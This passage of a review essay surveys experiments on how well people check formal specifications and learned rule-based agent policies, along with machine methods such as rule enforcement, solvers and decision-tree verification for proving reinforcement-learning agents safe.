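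Expertise was the strongest predictor of correct answers in Vinter and colleagues' model of the if-then tasks, a more encouraging result than the weak correlation in the STL experiment. But participants needed a single step of reasoning for the Z tasks, whereas for the STL tasks they had to consider everything a specification allowed, which hardly anybody has practice doing.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of a course on the specification language Z. The students answered 89 per cent of the questions about symbols correctly and 79 per cent of those about implications (if-then statements), but only 66 per cent when one implication contained another. They scored lowest, at 63 per cent, on operations that did not cover every situation. The low-oxygen gap in the Seaquest rules is the same kind of fault, which readers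 can find only by noticing that a line is missing.

Statements about time cause their own problems. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), which has "always" and "eventually" but no numerical time limits. They began the project after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They asked students and researchers to translate English into LTL and LTL into English.

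| Wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing LTL was to leave out an "always". The formula "not in lava" restricts only the first moment, so an agent could satisfy it by starting on a safe square and walking into the lava on its next move. Some readers also assumed an "always" that the formula lacked. If the writer omits an "always" and the reviewer assumes it is there, both will approve a formula that doesn't mean what they think it means. The formula "x until y" requires y to happen at some point, but half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 translated it into English as if y might never happen.

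Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula, which is much easier than judging every sequence the formula allows. Siu and colleagues re-examined the answers and found that people generally did well. But in one round, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the sequence broke the formula. That round had only 11 students, so it is weak evidence of a general bias towards answering that a sequence satisfies the formula.

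Ready-made sentence patterns may help people avoid such mistakes. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 215 participants wrote specifications. Those built from a catalogue of common patterns were more often correct than those written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The experiment did not test how well people check specifications written by someone else.

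### Judging examples instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues proposed exploring three ways to help reviewers: letting them choose between several specifications, showing them examples of the behaviour each one allows, and rewriting specifications in equivalent forms that suit people better. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents pick, a tool from Brown University that combines the first two. It is built for people who ask a language model to write a formal expression and then must decide whether to trust the result.

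The user describes in ordinary language what the expression should do, and the language model writes several candidates, usually about four. The tool then calculates examples on which the candidates disagree and shows them two at a time. The user can accept or reject each example, or answer "unsure". The tool discards a candidate after two votes against it, and stops when no candidates remain or when only one remains and has enough support.

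One of the LTL tasks shows how this works. A panel has coloured lights, and the description is that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or at some later time. Two of the candidates are:

`A: G(red → F blue)`

`B: red → F blue`

Candidate A is correct. Candidate B lacks the "always" (G), so it applies only to the first moment. To separate them, the tool can show a sequence in which all the lights are off at first, the red light comes on at the second step, and everything stays off after that. Candidate B allows this sequence because red was off at the start, but Candidate A does not. The user can reject the sequence without noticing the missing G, because they only have to compare it with the description and see that blue never came on. The rejection counts as a vote against B.

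Prasad and colleagues tested the tool on people they recruited online, with 50 in each group. Some tasks involved regular expressions, which are patterns that describe strings of characters. Others involved access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with which files. One group chose from a list of candidates without help. The other two groups judged examples, one with the candidates on the screen and one with them hidden.

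| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, candidates visible | Judged examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

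People who judged examples scored higher than the first group in all seven tasks, and at least one of the differences was significant in five of them. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference. In the group that chose from the list, even among the 13 people who said they regularly used regular expressions, nobody got both the a-and-b words and the dates right.

The access-control results are the most relevant to agents because these policies consist of conditional rules that can interact. In the gradebook, for example, a teaching assistant may also be a student, so two sets of rules can apply to the same person. When people who judged examples made mistakes, they were two to four times as likely as the others to reject every candidate. This is usually safer than accepting a slightly wrong policy, because a person left with no policy knows that something is wrong.

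For LTL, Prasad and colleagues had no control group and instead compared 50 novices who used the tool with people in two earlier studies who had learned LTL. The novices got 56.0 per cent right, against 43.3 and 44.0 per cent in the earlier studies. The result is weaker than it looks, because the earlier participants had to write a formula, while the novices only judged sequences of lights and never read a formula. Most of the advantage also came from one of the three tasks, in which the red light had to be on exactly once. The differences in the other two tasks were not significant.

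Because the tool looks for examples on which the candidates disagree, the user may never see one that reveals a fault shared by all of them. With calendar dates, every candidate was wrong, but about a third of those who judged examples failed to reject every one. Someone checking a finished agent usually has only one policy, so the examples would have to come from somewhere else, such as a computer search for violations of a stated requirement.

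### Learned trees and learned game rules

Only two of the experiments gave people rules that a machine had learned for a task with several steps. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and colleagues, 2020) gave 15 people three policies each for CartPole, a pole-balancing task: a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. Participants traced each policy's calculation by hand to predict its action in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as much easier to understand than the network, and worked faster with both.

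The comparison gave the network an advantage, because Silva and colleagues had simplified its weights to spare participants the arithmetic. Participants who later saw the full version said they would have given up. So trees and short lists are probably easier to follow than networks. But the study reports only ratings and times, not how many predictions were right. Ratings are poor evidence here, since participants in the STL experiment also preferred one format and did no better with it.

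Silva and colleagues came close to running a more useful test. Their list of rules was a real learned policy that averaged 414 points, compared with the full 500 before they simplified its conditions. The tree averaged 499.5. Something in the list was making the pole fall, but they didn't ask participants to identify whether the list or the tree was worse, or to explain why.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measured what people could do after studying learned rules. Their program learned to win noughts and crosses, and they disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources so that participants would not recognise it. A pair means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The learned rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none. The longer rule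 for winning in three moves is to make exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, choosing it so that the two-move rule applies after the block.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced the first 15 again in rotated or mirrored form. During training, one group saw only which moves were right, and the other also saw explanations based on the learned rules. Compared with practice alone, short rules that were easy to apply significantly improved play, while rules that were too complex made it significantly worse, even though they were correct.

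Ai and colleagues propose two limits that a helpful set of rules has to respect. One is on the number of possible rule sets a learner has to search through in order to grasp the right one. With m templates, p predicates, j conditions per rule and n rules, they estimate this number as

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

With four templates, five predicates and two conditions, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 possible single rules but 250,000 possible sets of two. The other limit is that applying the rules has to take clearly less mental effort than solving the problem from scratch. The idea of a pair helps because a player can count pairs at a glance instead of imagining the next moves. Both limits are conjectures about how people learn, and the formula is not a measurement. Still, if a few rules about noughts and crosses can be too much for people, NUDGE's 16 rules for Seaquest are unlikely to be easy.

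None of these experiments measured how many reviewers found errors planted in a learned rule policy. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) noted that there was little research on how people interpret machine-learned rules, so it drew its evidence from general psychology. An experiment could use errors in existing rules. Garrido-Merchán's DoorKey program contains a rule that makes the agent toggle a locked door without the key, and the published 3Fishes rules support moving both up and down under identical conditions. Researchers could mix these rules with corrected versions, show them to a hundred people, and count how many find the errors.

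### Novices, single sessions and a different kind of rule

Most participants in the STL experiments were beginners. Only 13 of 62 in the first and 7 of 55 in the second rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Defenders of readable rules can fairly object that a company would presumably employ people who know both the notation and the machine. Accuracy in the if-then tasks rose with years of experience in Z, which partly supports the objection. But knowing the notation helped only slightly with STL, and the people who knew it best were confident whether or not they were right. Nobody has yet tested reviewers who know the task itself well.

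Both STL experiments also lasted a single session. The benefits of active learning are best documented over a whole term, and people who spent months looking for faults in specifications might get much better at it. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods courses include little practice of this kind, so even the experts were new to the task.

Real reviewers would also have more at stake, more time, and colleagues to check their work. But additional reviewers help less if everyone makes the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss a fault with probability 0.4 would all miss it about 6 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but 40 per cent of the time if they always made the same errors. Vinter and colleagues found that errors tended to cluster on the same wrong answers, and they warn that a team reviewing a specification together could therefore overlook them.

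The most serious objection is that an STL specification differs from a policy made of if-then rules. The specification allows a set of routes, and the reader has to consider them all. A policy that always picks the same action in a given situation produces a single route from each starting position if the game involves no chance. A patient reader with a picture of one DoorKey grid and three rules can follow the agent to the end. Such policies may well be easier to check than the specifications in these experiments, so the results should not be treated as error rates for reading DoorKey rules.

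But this advantage disappears quickly. Following the agent through one grid checks only that grid, and even Garrido-Merchán's small key-and-door puzzle has thousands of reachable states. If the rules have weights, as in NUDGE, every action has some probability, so the reader again has to consider many routes from the same start. The reader also still has to look for a bad case rather than stop at a good one, which is where participants in the STL experiments most often went wrong.

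## Checking rules by machine

Participants in the specification experiments often stopped once they found a good route. A computer can search for bad routes instead, and for some small policies it can prove that there are none. People still have to specify how the environment works and which behaviour counts as bad.

### Enforcing rules on a trained agent

The least demanding kind of check needs only a way to run the agent in its environment, not a formal description of it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, LEGIBLE. It draws on *metamorphic testing*, which software testers use when they can't specify the right output but know how the outputs for different inputs should relate. For example, nobody can fully define what a cat looks like, but an image classifier that recognises a cat should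 also recognise it in a rotated copy of the picture.

LEGIBLE first mines rules from the trained policy. The team ran each agent for 600 episodes and recorded its decisions. A rule-learning program then looked for conditions under which the agent takes an action, and for conditions under which it gives that action the lowest Q-value. The program favoured conditions that had a strong influence on the network's choices. The team discarded rules that were right less than 90 per cent of the time or applied in fewer than 1 per cent of situations. In Pac-Man, where the agent eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, one of the mined rules was, in simpler notation:

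`avoid(north) ← wall(north)`

In the second step, the user supplies a relation between situations. Here it is that if the maze turns by 90 degrees, the right action turns with it. LEGIBLE applies this relation repeatedly and gets three more rules:

`avoid(east) ← wall(east)`

`avoid(south) ← wall(south)`

`avoid(west) ← wall(west)`

The third step is to run the agent again with the whole set of rules enforced. Suppose the agent has a wall to its east, and its Q-values are 5.0 for east and 4.8 for north. On its own it would walk into the wall, stay where it is and lose a point. With the rules it goes north instead. LEGIBLE also forces a recommended action if all the recommending rules that apply agree on it. If the return rises significantly, the agent had learned how to act in one situation but not in all the related ones.

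Tappler and colleagues found almost the same weakness in two of their mazes. The agents had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food to the north, and extending this rule to all four directions raised the return. In one maze, the mined rule for another direction had six conditions instead of two.

The team tested five agents in each of six Pac-Man mazes and five driving tasks. For comparison, they also enforced random rules of similar length. They then combined the helpful rule sets one at a time, keeping each addition only if the average return went up.

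| Environment | Generalised sets that helped | Random sets that helped | Return without rules | Return with combined rules | Return after twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13% | 1% | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| Medium maze | 8% | 4% | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
| Original maze | 16% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
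| Original, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361 | 777 | 499 |

The combined rules helped more than doubling the training did in every environment, though the gain at the intersection was small.

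### What a rise or a fall in return proves

Some of the individual successes are probably luck. The team tested about 100 rule sets per agent in most environments and counted a rise as significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If 100 sets made no difference, between two and five would still pass by chance. The 5 per cent success rate on the highway could therefore mean very little, but chance can't explain a return that quadruples.

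A real rise in average reward shows that the agent's decisions could have earned more, but not that the rule is right every time it applies. A rule that prevents a hundred wasted moves but blocks one necessary escape can still raise the average. And if the reward is flawed, a rise may not mean better behavior. In Kangaroo, a rule to stay in the corner and punch would have raised the score of an agent that had started to climb.

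A fall in return is harder to interpret. The mined rule may describe a bad habit, or the user's relation may be false. In the driving tasks, one relation turned rules for changing to the left lane into rules for changing to the right, which would be a mistake on a road where drivers may overtake only on the left. Random rules did better than generalised ones in three of the five driving tasks, and Tappler and colleagues suggest their relations may not have suited these environments. If the return stays the same, the agent may already obey the rule, or the rule may rarely apply.

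### Turning a policy into a formula

LEGIBLE can find weaknesses only in the episodes it plays. To rule out a fault, researchers write the policy, the environment and the fault as one logical formula and give it to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any solution is a *counterexample*, a specific case in which the agent misbehaves. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the agent cannot misbehave in that way. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this approach for neural policies.

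Imagine a robot in a corridor with lava at the end. It starts between 5 and 10 squares from the lava, moves two squares at a time, and follows two rules:

`forward ← distance ≥ 2`

`stop ← distance < 2`

These look careful, since the robot moves two squares only if it has at least two squares to go. Write dₜ for its distance from the lava after t steps, always a whole number. The formula for three steps has three parts, all of which must hold:

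start: 5 ≤ d₀ ≤ 10

each step: (dₜ ≥ 2 and dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 2) or (dₜ < 2 and dₜ₊₁ = dₜ)

fault: d₁ = 0 or d₂ = 0 or d₃ = 0

The solver would return the only solution, in which the robot starts 6 squares away and goes to 4, 2 and 0. A tester who tried the other five starting squares for three steps would see nothing wrong. If the formula covered only two steps, it would have no solution, and the robot would pass the check.

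Changing the 2 to a 3 in both rules repairs them. Proving that the repaired robot is safe however long it runs requires an *inductive invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step and excludes the fault. "The distance is at least 1" is such an invariant. A robot at distance 3 or more moves and is still at least 1 away, and a robot closer than that stays where it is.

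Many tools check only single decisions, for instance whether an agent ever chooses "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. As Marzari and colleagues explain, this is less demanding because it needs no model of the environment, but it misses faults that develop over time. The agent described earlier, which unlocks a door and then can't pick up the ball because it is still holding the key, could pass such a check on every decision. Only a check of whole episodes would find the fault, using a property such as "the agent eventually picks up the ball".

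### Early proofs about trees and programs

Solvers can check decision trees easily because each question in a tree is already a simple logical condition. For a neural network, the number of cases a solver may have to consider grows exponentially with the network's size. Partly for this reason, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced the VIPER algorithm in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They measured how far the inputs of a Pong agent could shift before its action changed. This took under 3 seconds per situation for a tree with 769 nodes. For a neural network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

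They could not prove that the tree wins at Atari Pong, because they had no model of the game. Instead they wrote a simplified version in which a wall replaces the opponent, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played it perfectly in tests. They then tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, which would mean the agent never loses. The solver found a counterexample, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen.

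Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. The first adds a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, and the second lengthens the paddle slightly. With either repair, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the agent never loses. A person still has to judge which repair is acceptable, since the first changes the agent and the second changes the game.

Using a linear approximation of the physics, they proved that a tree balancing a pole on a moving cart keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. With a closer approximation, they proved that another tree brings the cart and pole to their target position if both start very near it, with no time limit. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) also avoided a time limit, by searching for a program and an inductive invariant together. If one simple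 program could not be proved safe from every starting state, the search added others for the remaining states. It succeeded on all 15 control problems, which had 2 to 18 variables, in 41 to 1,217 seconds.

A proof about such a program does not cover the network it imitates, so Zhu and colleagues used the program as a shield. The network chooses each action unless the next state would violate the invariant, in which case the program takes over. In 1,000 simulated runs of a pendulum, the network alone broke the safety condition 60 times. With the shield it never did, and the program intervened only 65 times.

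The pendulum program is easy to verify but not to read. It has three branches, and the condition for the first is a polynomial with 13 terms, beginning with 17,533 times the fourth power of the angle.

### Larger trees and longer proofs

Verified policies are still small. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained trees up to seven questions deep, with at most 128 end points. Its program treats the full range of starting states as a box, cuts it wherever the tree's answer changes, calculates where each piece goes in one step, and repeats. For the original corridor robot, the box 5–10 becomes 3–8 and then 1–6. The program cuts 1–6 at 2, and the upper piece, 2–6, moves to 0–4, which includes the lava. The boxes can be slightly too large, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but "unsafe" can be a false alarm.

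König and colleagues also used the unsafe regions for training, starting half of the practice episodes there. In one task, a car has to build up enough momentum to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. None of the 12 original trees could do this from every starting position. After at most five rounds of extra training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably could. When the extra training used only ordinary starting positions, 46 runs did. The median verification took 23 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

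Balancing the pole was harder. The training raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. Most runs ended because the program ran out of memory. The median verification took 180 seconds.

The same study shows that a high return can be weak evidence of safety. König and colleagues extracted 21 new trees with VIPER and found real failures before step 200 in 20 of them. One of these trees had a nearly perfect return and failed from only 12 of 100 million starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of these failures. A ten-step proof like the one from 2018 would also have missed these failures.

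In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) checked much larger trees, with about 1,800 questions each. The trees imitate networks that steer drones across a 20-by-20 grid to reach three targets. Because starting positions are random, they used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event. With five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent.

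This proof is weaker than the others. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and estimated from recordings how the other drones would behave. They put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. They say the total would still be well below the 1 per cent limit, but 1.68 points is above it.

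The result also says little about the networks. The trees disagreed with them on 2.1 per cent of decisions, and an episode has 200 steps. In the worst case, every disagreement could cause a collision, so the bound for the networks is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

The bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. This method would guarantee the 1 per cent limit only if the trees disagreed with the networks on no more than about one decision in 29,000. The evidence for the networks comes from 10,000 simulated episodes, 0.2 per cent of which had collisions.

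None of these studies verified weighted logic rules like NUDGE's. Since NUDGE gives every action some probability, a solver would find that almost any accident is possible, and a reviewer would need a tool like PRISM to learn how likely each one is. For logic programs, the closest equivalent is Garrido-Merchán's exact calculation for the small key-and-door puzzle.

### Generating behaviour for people to judge

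Software can also help people check whether they have written down the right property. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) describes a project to express dangerous motorway situations in signal temporal logic (STL), and a tool called the STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, and the tool constructs an example of behaviour that satisfies it. If the example is something the formula was meant to exclude, the formula is wrong.

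The team's first definition of danger was much too loose. They discovered this when the tool produced an example in which two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other. They replaced the definition with one based on an established measure of safe distance.

The tool can also compare two versions of a formula by looking for behaviour that satisfies one but not the other. Take the earlier specification in which somebody had typed 20 instead of 30. A comparison with the correct version amounts to solving:

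`G[0,20](d > 1) and F[0,30](g < 1) and not G[0,30](d > 1)`

Every solution is a route that reaches the goal in time and stays clear of the opponents for 20 steps, but gets too close to one of them in the last ten.

The comparison works only if someone has written a second version or can state separately what counts as losing. If the user asks only for an example that satisfies the faulty formula, the tool might produce a harmless route. The user might then approve the formula, as some participants did after drawing harmless routes themselves.

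The evidence that the STL Debugger helps is its developers' experience. They found it useful even though they already knew logic, but they did not compare people who used it with people who didn't. The experiments with pick are better evidence that judging examples helps, although they tested a different tool.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about an agent applies only to the model of the environment used in the formula. If the corridor robot sometimes slips three squares instead of two, the repaired rules are no longer safe, because the robot can slide into the lava from a distance of 3. Engineers can include such slips in the model only if they anticipate them.

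The proof also assumes that the predicates are accurate. In the airlock example, a solver could prove that the robot only drives through a door for which open(X) is true. With the inverted detectors, open(X) is true when the door is closed, so the same proof would show that the robot only drives at closed doors.

The property being checked can also be too narrow. In the pole-balancing task, König and colleagues verified the first 200 steps, but an episode lasts up to 500. As the number of provably safe steps rose, the average return fell from 496 to 423, a decline that could not be seen from the proofs alone. They think a likely reason is that their extra training episodes stopped at step 200, so the agents got no practice with later steps.

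The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the number of steps it covers. If a tree cuts every box in two at each step, a single box becomes about a billion after 30 steps. König and colleagues got further by discarding any box that lies inside another with the same action, but they still ran out of memory. More complicated invariants can also take too long to find. For a line of eight cars, Zhu and colleagues found one with terms up to the fourth power in nine minutes, but a search that allowed terms up to the eighth power had not finished after two hours.

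Adding objects has a similar effect. Farooq and Iqbal's check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and nearly four hours for seven. In a key-and-door puzzle with 36 open squares, going from one key to four multiplies the number of possible layouts by about 39,000 if the keys all have different colours. The rules for choosing a key would stay the same length, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the check had become harder.
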